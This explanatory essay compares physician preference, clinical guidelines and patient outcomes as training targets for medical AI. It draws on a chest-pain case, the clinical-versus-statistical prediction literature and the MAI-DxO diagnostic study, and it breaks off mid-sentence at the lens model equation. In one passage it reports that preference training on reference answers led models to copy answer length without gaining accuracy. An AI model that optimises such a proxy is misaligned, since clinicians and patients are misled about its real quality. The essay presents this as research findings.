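# Expert Preference, Clinical Guidelines and Patient Outcomes as Training Targets for Medical AI

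## What can a medical AI be trained to match?

A medical AI is a computer system that uses information about a patient to give a diagnosis, prediction or advice. Many recent ones are large language models, programs that first learn to write by predicting the next word in huge collections of text. Developers then train them further so that their answers suit a purpose. This training needs a target, which is a measure of how good an answer is. Researchers call the resulting score a reward.

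Developers can train medical AI to match three main targets. Expert preference is a physician's judgement of which answer is better, or of whether an answer meets a criterion. A guideline-grounded reward is a score for agreement with published clinical recommendations, ideally weighted by the strength of their evidence. An outcome-grounded reward is a score computed from what happened to patients, such as whether they survived, had complications or returned to hospital. All three lead to the same answer on many questions, but where they conflict, the choice of target affects the advice patients get.

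### One patient with chest pain

According to *The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin*, more than 7 million people a year go to emergency departments in the United States with chest pain. Few of them turn out to have acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks.

Suppose one of these patients is a 56-year-old woman whose chest began to feel tight five hours ago. She smokes, and her father had a heart attack at about her age. Her electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal. Her level of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, is too low for a high-sensitivity test to detect. An AI must advise her doctor whether the hospital should test further for a heart attack, with a second troponin measurement and then a stress test or a scan of the coronary arteries, or send her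 home with a follow-up appointment.

To train on expert preference, a developer would show physicians both answers and ask which is better. Many might choose the one with more testing, because missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim (Obermeyer, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, lecture slides), while an unnecessary stress test has few consequences for the physician. *Derivation of a HEAR Pathway for Emergency Department Chest Pain Patients* points out that, whatever guidelines recommend, physicians make the final decision on repeat troponin tests in practice. But physicians also disagree with each other. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. They all agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, and the majority vote became the training label. The "preferred"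 advice for the woman with chest pain could therefore be an answer that one of the three physicians thought was worse.

By contrast, a reward based on the American guideline would favour sending her home. *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) defines low risk as a chance below 1% of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days. She qualifies because she had a normal ECG and undetectable troponin more than three hours after the pain began, and the committee considers it "reasonable" to discharge such patients without urgent cardiac testing. It is less clear how heavily the reward should penalise advice to test her urgently, because the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2021), a one-page list of the same guideline's main messages, uses stronger wording: urgent testing "is not needed" for low-risk patients. Earlier guidelines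 broadly recommended a stress test within 72 hours for acute chest pain, so a model trained on them would have learned to recommend one for her.

Suppose the hospital sends her home and she has a heart attack nine days later. An outcome-grounded reward would count the advice to discharge her as a mistake, although it followed the guideline exactly. Such cases are rare. Gulati and colleagues cite 15 studies with more than 9,600 patients in which about 998 of every 1,000 people cleared by high-sensitivity troponin went 30 days without a heart attack or death. One patient's outcome is therefore very noisy evidence of whether the advice was good, and training on outcomes depends on averages over many patients. The developer must also decide which entry in the record counts as a heart attack. Obermeyer calls this "a data question" and asks whether the label should be a raised troponin, a particular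 change on the ECG or something else.

### How a target becomes behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model towards any of these targets. Developers collect questions paired with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. For the woman with chest pain, the answer to imitate could be a physician's advice or a paragraph that follows the guideline.

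Training a model to imitate answers does not always improve its answers to new questions. Lyu and colleagues tried it with HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians (*Medmarks*, 2026). They used 3,000 questions for training and held back 2,000. A larger model that could see the criteria wrote 9,000 answers, and the team fine-tuned a small model on them. The small model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the held-back questions showed no lasting improvement. The study tested only one small model and one training recipe, so the result may not apply to imitation in general.

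In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying given ones. A scorer grades each answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a fixed rule, such as one that gives one point if the advice matches the guideline and zero otherwise.

Physicians cannot grade every answer that a model writes during training, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a second model in their place. Physicians first compare pairs of answers. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts the physicians' choices. *ProMedical* (2026) sets out the usual formula:

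P(y_w ≻ y_l | q) = σ( r(q, y_w) − r(q, y_l) )

Here q is the question, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and r the reward model's score. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the physicians' choice, and an answer that scores two points higher than the other has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the physicians' recorded choices as probable as possible. The medical AI is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually without a physician reading them.

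Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and the same formula but needs no separate reward model. In place of r, it uses a measure of how much more probable an answer is under the model being trained than under a frozen copy of the original. Training widens the gap in this measure between preferred and rejected answers. The results depend heavily on how developers build the pairs. Physicians' time is expensive, so many teams use the reference answer from their fine-tuning data as the preferred one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found that, in models that read medical images, this shortcut led the model to copy the length of the reference answers with no gain in medical accuracy.

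Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers about the woman with chest pain score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable, and does not directly adjust the middle two. If all four had the same score, the model would learn nothing from the question.

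The training method does not determine what the model is trained to match. GRPO works the same way whether the score comes from a reward model fitted to physicians' choices, from a check against a guideline or from hospital records, and developers can build DPO pairs from any of these. A score given by another language model is still a judgement. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) distinguishes such feedback from rewards that a fixed rule can verify, because the grading model may pass on its own preferences and biases.

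### Prediction and decision

The hospital cannot decide whether to test the woman from her risk of a heart attack alone, because the decision also depends on what testing would change. Suppose a model correctly gives her a 0.5% chance of a heart attack within 30 days. Among 1,000 women like her, five will have a heart attack. If testing leads to treatment that prevents three of the five, a hospital may well think it worthwhile to test all 1,000. If it prevents none, the tests bring only expense, some radiation and a few needless invasive procedures. For low-risk patients, Gulati and colleagues found no evidence that stress testing or cardiac imaging within 30 days improves outcomes. That looks more like the second case, although a lack of evidence for a benefit does not prove that there is none.

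The 0.5% also depends on how hospitals treated past patients. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains that an outcome model predicts what will happen if doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. Perhaps earlier patients like this woman did well because hospitals kept them overnight and caught the few heart attacks early. Her predicted risk would then be low partly because of testing, and a hospital that stopped testing because of the low prediction would raise the actual risk for patients like her.

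An accurate prediction model can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who had most to gain now die sooner, which widens the gap in survival between the two groups, and the model separates them better. The paper includes a proof for a simplified setting with a single yes-or-no patient feature. If a treatment helps everyone and the hospital reserves it for patients with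 good predictions, the model's ability to rank patients by risk never gets worse after deployment. A hospital that monitored only this ability would not detect the harm.

According to *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), guidelines recommend prediction models as an aid to treatment decisions but give no guidance on how to use them for that purpose. Part of the decision also belongs to the patient. Two women with identical prospects may reasonably choose differently, one accepting a scan for reassurance and the other preferring to go home. The chest pain guideline recommends that doctors share the decision with patients whose condition is stable.

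### The training target and the later test

The target is the score that training raises, and it can differ from the test, which is the measure used to judge the finished system. For example, a developer might train a model on physicians' preferences and then count deaths among the patients it advised on. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard the cluster randomised trial as the ultimate test for a model that will guide treatment. In such a trial, researchers give the model to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians did not get it.

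One such trial, RAPIDx AI, reported by the European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024), took place in the emergency departments of 12 Australian hospitals. Six of them received an AI tool that helped doctors interpret troponin results in line with the international definition of a heart attack. In these hospitals, doctors performed invasive angiography on 5% of patients whom the tool did not classify as having a heart attack from a ruptured coronary plaque, compared with 9.4% in the other hospitals. They prescribed statins to 82% of patients whom it did classify that way, compared with 68%. The tool made care more evidence-based but made no detectable difference to outcomes. Within six months, 26.0% of patients in the AI hospitals and 26.4% in the others had died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a cardiovascular problem. A trial in 12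 hospitals could have missed a small benefit, but looking only at prescriptions and procedures would still have given too favourable an impression of the tool.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, covers trials that also vary widely in what they measured. In one, 50 physicians worked through standardised cases with or without a language model. Their median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the trial did not measure effects on patients. In another, which included 15,965 hospital patients, an AI read ECGs and warned physicians about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, against 4.3% in the control group. This AI only made predictions, so predictions can help patients when physicians respond to them well, but finding this out required measuring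 deaths in a randomised trial.

### The case for each target

Supporters of expert preference argue that guidelines and hospital records leave out much of what makes advice good, such as whether an answer admits doubt or needlessly frightens the patient. Lyu and colleagues argue that the right answer depends on urgency, uncertainty and how much the reader knows, all of which a physician can weigh. Physicians can also judge an answer immediately, without waiting for patient outcomes.

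Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) reply in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that relying on expert opinion risks building regional biases and individual clinicians' quirks into the model. They would tie the reward to version-tracked guidelines based on systematic reviews and ratings under GRADE, a standard scheme for grading medical evidence. One physician's unease about the woman with chest pain would then count for less than studies of thousands of patients like her.

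Supporters of outcome-grounded reward argue that physicians' preferences and guidelines are both indirect guides to what helps patients, and that developers should measure directly whether patients benefit. They can cite about seventy years of studies in which statistical rules, which are fixed formulas for making predictions from a patient's data, matched or beat clinicians' judgement. Obermeyer estimates that up to 90% of emergency tests for acute coronary syndrome are wasted while doctors still miss heart attacks, and proposes using AI to shift tests from patients whose risk is predictably low to high-risk patients who now go untested.

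## How often do statistical rules beat clinicians, and why?

### The record since 1954

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl examined which of two ways of making predictions about people was more accurate. In clinical prediction, a professional reviews the information about a person and makes an informal judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula turns the information into a forecast, based on how often similar people had the outcome in the past.

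The earliest study that Meehl found dates from 1928. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would offend again after release. Burgess listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

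Burgess then compared this sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men. When predicting that a man would keep to his parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85% of the time, the second 80%, and the rule 86%. For predictions of a violation, the figures were 30%, 51% and 51%. The rule therefore did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction. It also gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could mark a case as uncertain.

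Meehl discussed roughly a dozen other studies and kept collecting more for decades. In these studies, the statistical rules were seldom worse than the professionals and often much better.

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, is the best-known summary of this research. It is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 136 studies in which people and a mechanical procedure predicted the same outcomes. "Mechanical" means any fixed procedure, including ones not fitted to past outcomes. Some studies reported the share of correct predictions and others reported a correlation between predictions and outcomes, so the team converted all the results to a common scale before averaging them. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better than the clinicians' predictions in 63 studies, about equal in 65, and clearly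 worse in eight. According to Recht, "clearly" means a gap of roughly five percentage points or more. The advantage did not depend on how experienced the clinicians were, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) covers 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. In its strictest sample, which had 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. Statistical methods did better in 52% of these comparisons, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two performed similarly in 38%.

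These gains are modest for any one patient. A relative gain of 13% would turn 47 correct predictions out of 100 into 53. A hospital that made 10,000 such predictions a year would get about 600 more of them right, using a formula that takes seconds to apply. The gains also varied a good deal between studies. In nearly half of Grove's studies the choice of method made little difference, but Recht notes that where the mechanical predictions were better, they were often far better.

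### Diagnosis in physical medicine

Much of this evidence is about predicting behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a student will do well at law school. A doctor treating a patient with chest pain needs to know whether the patient has a disease now. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that compared doctors' diagnoses with those of statistical rules, covering 13 medical conditions and checking both against an objective test.

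Most earlier reviews had reduced accuracy to one number. Sanders and colleagues instead counted missed diagnoses (ill patients whom the rule or the doctor had wrongly cleared) and the share of patients who were cleared and could therefore avoid further tests. If two methods miss equally many patients, the one that clears more people has fewer false positives (healthy patients wrongly classed as ill). The 46 comparisons came out as follows.

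| Missed diagnoses, rule compared with doctors | Comparisons | False positives under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 2 | More in both |
| About the same | 36 | Fewer in 9 |
| More | 8 | Fewer in 2 |

No comparison found that the rule both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than doctors did. The rule was plainly better in nine comparisons, where it cleared more patients without missing more disease. Doctors were plainly better in at least six, where the rule missed more disease without reducing false positives. These results favor rules much less than Grove's do.

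Sanders and colleagues think the differences probably come from thresholds, meaning how likely a disease must be before a doctor or a rule treats the patient as possibly having it. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people come to hospital with chest pain and 50 of them are having a heart attack. Doctors send 300 for further tests and miss three of the heart attacks. A rule with a lower threshold sends 600 for tests and misses one. The doctors are more accurate overall, classifying 744 patients correctly to the rule's 448. But the rule finds two more heart attacks and produces 298 more false positives, or 149 for each extra heart attack found. A hospital that considers a missed heart attack worse than 149 unnecessary work-ups should choose the rule.

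Developers face the same choice when they design a reward. If each correct classification earns one point, a missed heart attack counts the same as an unnecessary test. Few physicians would accept that, and a model trained on this reward would learn to clear too many patients.

The 2015 review's literature search ended in 2013. The studies it covered applied each rule on its own, so they do not show how well doctors do when they use a rule as an aid. The doctors may also have noticed things about the patient that the rule did not include.

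### Why rules tend to win

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. The argument starts with a group of patients whose recorded data are identical. Let q be the fraction of the group who turn out to have the disease, p the prediction, and S(p, y) the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, where y is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. If every patient in the group gets the same prediction, the average penalty is

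q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0)

The prediction that minimizes the average penalty depends only on q, the group's actual rate, and on the choice of penalty. One common penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)², the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y. Under this penalty, the best prediction is q.

Suppose that 200 patients have the same recorded data and ten of them have a heart attack, so q is 5%. A rule that gives each of them a 5% risk has an average Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. Now suppose a doctor acts on a hunch and gives half of them a 10% risk and the other half no risk. If the hunch has nothing to do with who has a heart attack, the doctor's score is 0.05, worse than the rule's. If all ten heart attacks occur in the half that the doctor thought riskier, the score is 0.045, better than the rule's. So a doctor who gives different risks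 to patients with the same recorded data loses accuracy unless those differences reflect real differences in risk.

Consistency is a major advantage of statistical rules. A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, while a doctor's answer may shift with tiredness, a recent bad case or the order in which the doctor learns the facts. Doctors also disagree with each other, as the split votes in *ClinAlign* showed, and when their predictions for the same patient conflict, they cannot all be right.

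Formulas also give each factor the same weight every time. A person can easily give too much weight to a striking detail, such as unusually pale skin, and too little to a dull one, such as age. The exact weights seem to matter less than applying them consistently, since Burgess weighted all 21 factors equally and still did as well as the psychiatrists. Even a formula fitted to an expert's own judgements, known as a model of the expert, can predict outcomes better than that expert.

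Statistical rules also benefit from feedback that clinicians rarely get. The people who fit a rule have the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of patients in one table. An emergency doctor who sends a woman with chest pain home may never find out what happened to her, particularly if she has a heart attack and is taken to a different hospital. Without that information, the doctor cannot learn which hunches to trust. Hospital records have related gaps because doctors do not test everyone, so a rule can lack some of the same information.

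### The conditions on Meehl's result

Recht sets out the conditions under which the result applies. The question must have a small number of possible answers, as does the question of whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The clinician and the rule must have the same information, in a form that a machine can read. Predictions must be judged by their average success over many people. Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

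Recht calls the result an example of "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines which method is best. A statistical method should be expected to win when statistics are used to pick the winner. The average may also leave out things that a patient or doctor cares about, and for the person affected by a decision, its effect on them matters more than its effect on the average.

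The mathematical argument is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that some rule is unbeatable once the true rates are known. A hospital has to estimate those rates from past patients and hope that future ones are similar. An actual rule may use too few factors, or so many that no clear pattern emerges, and records about people often have gaps. Rules also go out of date as patients and treatments change. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, whereas medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years. These problems may explain some of the cases where clinicians did better.

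The question "Will this patient have a heart attack within 30 days?" meets all of these conditions. For questions like that, seventy years of evidence suggest that a developer with good outcome data should not train a medical AI to copy physicians' estimates. "How should I explain this result to a frightened patient?" meets almost none of the conditions, so the comparisons between formulas and clinicians give no reason to trust or distrust physicians' preferences on that question.

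### Unique patients and broken legs

Many clinicians have rejected Meehl's conclusion on the grounds that every patient is different. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because that person's future depends on their own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied to such arguments in 1952 that if each patient is truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients cannot guide treatment either.

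Meehl took exceptions seriously and gave the best-known example of one. Suppose a formula correctly gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any given Friday. If the professor has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows this will lower the prediction to nearly zero, but a formula that doesn't include broken legs will still give 90%. Medicine has many such facts. For example, a patient with a low risk score might mention that the pain feels exactly like an earlier heart attack.

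Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot "broken legs", decisive facts that a rule leaves out, but insisted on counting how often they are right when they think they have found one. Suppose a rule answers a yes-or-no question correctly for about 90% of patients. Overriding it gives the right answer only when the rule is wrong, so a doctor's overrides raise accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases they override, even though it is wrong in only 10% of cases overall. Overrides based on broken legs easily meet that standard, but those based on a vague feeling that a patient is different may not, and doctors who override often are probably acting on such feelings in many cases.

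The test is much easier to pass when one error is far worse than the other. In the chest pain example, suppose a missed heart attack is as bad as 149 unnecessary work-ups. A doctor who overrides the rule to test a patient then needs to be right only about once in 150 times to break even. That doctor could score very poorly on accuracy and still be making good decisions. Evaluations of overrides should therefore measure their consequences as well as their accuracy.

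Clinicians also object that they lack their usual information in these studies. A doctor normally talks to the patient, examines them and decides what to ask next, while an experiment may provide only a sheet of numbers. The objection is reasonable, but researchers have partly tested it. Sanders and colleagues note that one line of research has consistently found statistical models more accurate even when clinicians collect the data they prefer. Grove also found that interviews put clinicians at a further disadvantage, perhaps because an interview can add many vivid details that predict nothing along with real information. In the 2015 review, however, where the questions were about disease, doctors mostly did about as well as the statistical models.

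### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent decades studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions quickly under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular patterns that a person could learn, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

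Some medical work meets both conditions. An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes. A radiologist who misreads a scan, however, may hear about it months later or not at all. A long-term forecast, such as whether a patient will become suicidal in the next five years, may meet neither condition, because the signs are weak and the outcome comes too late for the clinician to learn much from it. Statistical rules tend to have the advantage when signs are weak, since they can detect small regularities in large datasets and use them consistently.

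Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People can feel sure because a story is coherent, whether or not it is true. Meehl had made a similar point in the closing paragraph of his 1954 book. If a clinician says they feel surer this time, the sensible response is to look up how often they have been right when they felt that way.

A developer could use these conditions to decide which physicians' preferences to collect, and on which decisions. Physicians who regularly learn the results of a decision should be better judges of it than those who do not. Grove's results for experienced clinicians suggest that years of experience alone are not enough. A developer also should not simply give more weight to the ratings that physicians feel most certain about.

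### What changes when a machine can read free text

For most of this history, a formula could use only what someone had coded as a number or a category. Meehl wrote in 1986 that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. As Recht notes, large language models can now process detailed health records, so the range of machine-readable information is growing. If a nurse types that a patient has a broken leg, a model can take it into account even if nobody planned for it. This removes part of the clinician's old advantage, but someone still has to observe the fact and write it down.

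But a language model that reads a patient's notes is not automatically a statistical rule in Meehl's sense. The formulas in these studies predicted well mostly because they were based on counts of what had happened to earlier patients. A general-purpose language model learns mainly from text, and often from people's ratings of its answers, so its predictions may reflect what doctors write rather than what happens to patients. It may also be less consistent than a formula, since many models generate words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. The record since 1954 is therefore not direct evidence that language models will beat doctors, and researchers have to test that separately.

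### MAI-DxO

One of the most ambitious tests, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, evaluated Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that guides a language model through a diagnosis in steps. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version. The language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth argues for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

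Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI starts with only two or three sentences about the patient and must ask for everything else from a separate language model that has the full case file. If someone orders a test that the published case never mentions, this model invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong turn. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if any difference would not substantially change the patient's care. Physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with only five.

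According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

This comparison was much more open-ended than the ones Meehl had in mind, because the diagnosis could be almost any disease and both sides had to choose what information to gather instead of receiving the same fixed set. Meehl expected clinicians to be indispensable under such conditions.

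The comparison was still not entirely fair to doctors. In the 2025 version, the 21 physicians were all generalists, and the team told them not to use search engines because the published cases are online. The gap was 61 percentage points without reference materials and 47 in the later result with them, so the lack of references explains only part of it. EconoTimes also reports that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams. A family doctor would normally refer patients like these to a specialist, so a low score on such cases does not mean that the doctor would have treated the patient badly.

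The choice of cases matters even more. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in the complex cases were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the team could not measure false positives. The 2015 review shows how much a missing false-positive rate can hide. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would do well on the complex cases but could cause much unnecessary testing in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases are closer to normal practice, and MAI-DxO's lead over physicians was smaller there, at 33 percentage points.

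Most of the accuracy in the 2025 version came from the underlying language model rather than the panel. OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% on its own and 81.9% as part of MAI-DxO. The panel mainly reduced cost. The tests and visits that o3 ordered on its own would have cost an estimated $7,850 per case, compared with $4,735 for MAI-DxO and $2,963 for the physicians. A version of MAI-DxO with a budget reached 79.9% accuracy for about $2,400. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that diagnosis in the *Science* study also cost less when the orchestrator planned it than when doctors did.

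Other language models may be less economical. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. o3 behaved similarly without the panel. Cost seems to depend heavily on whether someone has instructed the system to consider cost, which is again a decision about how to weigh one kind of error against another.

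The study also counted a correct diagnosis as success, without measuring whether patients got better. Every patient was a simulation based on either a published case report or a database of emergency admissions. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians. That would be a more realistic test, although agreement with physicians would not show that patients' health improved.

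### The physicians' reply

Public claims about AI had already gone beyond this evidence. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told an audience in September 2026 that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He argued that a doctor with six minutes per visit cannot read a patient's record, which can run to a thousand pages. Earlier that month, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla had argued in *JAMA* that AI alone would probably do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than physicians, with or without AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations.

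The day after Kennedy's remarks, the association and five other large physician groups responded jointly in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). They named nobody, and they were not replying to MAI-DxO, because the *Science* paper appeared three weeks later. Littrell reports that they wrote that calling AI inherently better informed than physicians would "diminish physician expertise" and could damage patients' trust. They welcomed AI as a tool but stressed that physicians ask questions, understand each patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the care they give.

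The claim about circumstances is a version of the broken-leg argument, and researchers can test it as Meehl proposed, by counting how often a physician's knowledge of the patient leads to a better decision. The groups offered no such count. No accuracy score, however, could refute their point about responsibility. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) presents a similar argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a human must still weigh the patient's situation, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result. The physician Robert Wachter also expects AI to become good at making sense of messy real cases, but his *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) argues that Emanuel and Khosla's side gives too little weight to what physicians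 offer beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment.

Legal responsibility can also affect which advice physicians prefer. Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told an interviewer that a doctor who follows unusual AI advice has by definition violated the standard of care if the patient is harmed. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit, but the doctor gains no legal protection from having been right. According to Littrell, Anderson expects this imbalance to slow AI adoption. Physicians who rate answers for a training set may be similarly cautious and prefer the conventional answer even when another would be better for the patient.

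## What does a model of an expert learn, and what does it miss?

A reward model fitted to physicians' choices is a model of the expert, so it inherits any leaning towards the conventional answer. Around 1970, psychologists found that models of experts are often more accurate than the experts themselves. Their explanation also shows the limits of this improvement.

### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970) proposed fitting a formula to experts' own judgements, to help people who make forecasts but rarely learn how they turned out. One of his examples was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who judges from telephone calls how likely each caller is to attempt suicide and only occasionally hears what happened. Without outcomes, nobody can fit a statistical rule of the kind Meehl studied, but a formula can still be fitted to the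 psychologist's judgements.

Goldberg tested the idea on a problem where he already knew the answers. Meehl had collected results from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, for 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 scores and a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient from the scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then ran a linear regression for each psychologist, without using the diagnoses. The regression finds the 11 weights that best reproduce the psychologist's ratings when each score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up.

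The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models averaged 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they were based on. Models fitted to only 86 patients and tested on the other 775 still did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians are inconsistent. A clinician "has his days", and the resulting fluctuations in the ratings can only reduce accuracy. A regression over hundreds of ratings keeps the clinician's general policy, meaning how much each score usually counts, and drops the fluctuations. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues reached a related conclusion about judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). They trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions instead of defendants' behaviour,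 and the results suggested that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

The psychologists' policies were still far from the best available. A formula fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46 with the same 11 scores, and one that simply added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. Modelling the typical psychologist therefore closed only 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between that psychologist and the fitted formula.

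### Do the expert's weights matter?

If these models work because they capture an expert's wisdom, the expert's weights should predict better than arbitrary ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this by Dawes and Bernard Corrigan. For each of several datasets, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each factor so that, for example, better test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also put all the factors on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the actual results.

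| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Rule fitted to outcomes, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

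Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights in two rows and clearly better in the other two. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all four. In the three student datasets, they even beat the rule fitted to outcomes, because a regression on a small sample gives unstable weights. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per factor to do better than equal weights on new cases. The grades datasets had 90 students and ten factors, or nine cases per factor.

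Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights often rank people in nearly the same order. For example, if X and Y are unrelated factors, the results of X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each formula gives double weight to a different factor.

The judges, then, mostly contributed the choice of factors and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes gives a medical example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded specific features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression on the recorded features did predict survival, so the doctors had identified relevant features but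 combined them poorly in their ratings.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists use an equation from 1964 to separate the reasons why a judgement is accurate or inaccurate. It belongs to the "lens model", in which an expert sees the outcome only indirectly, through cues such as age or a test result. The equation is

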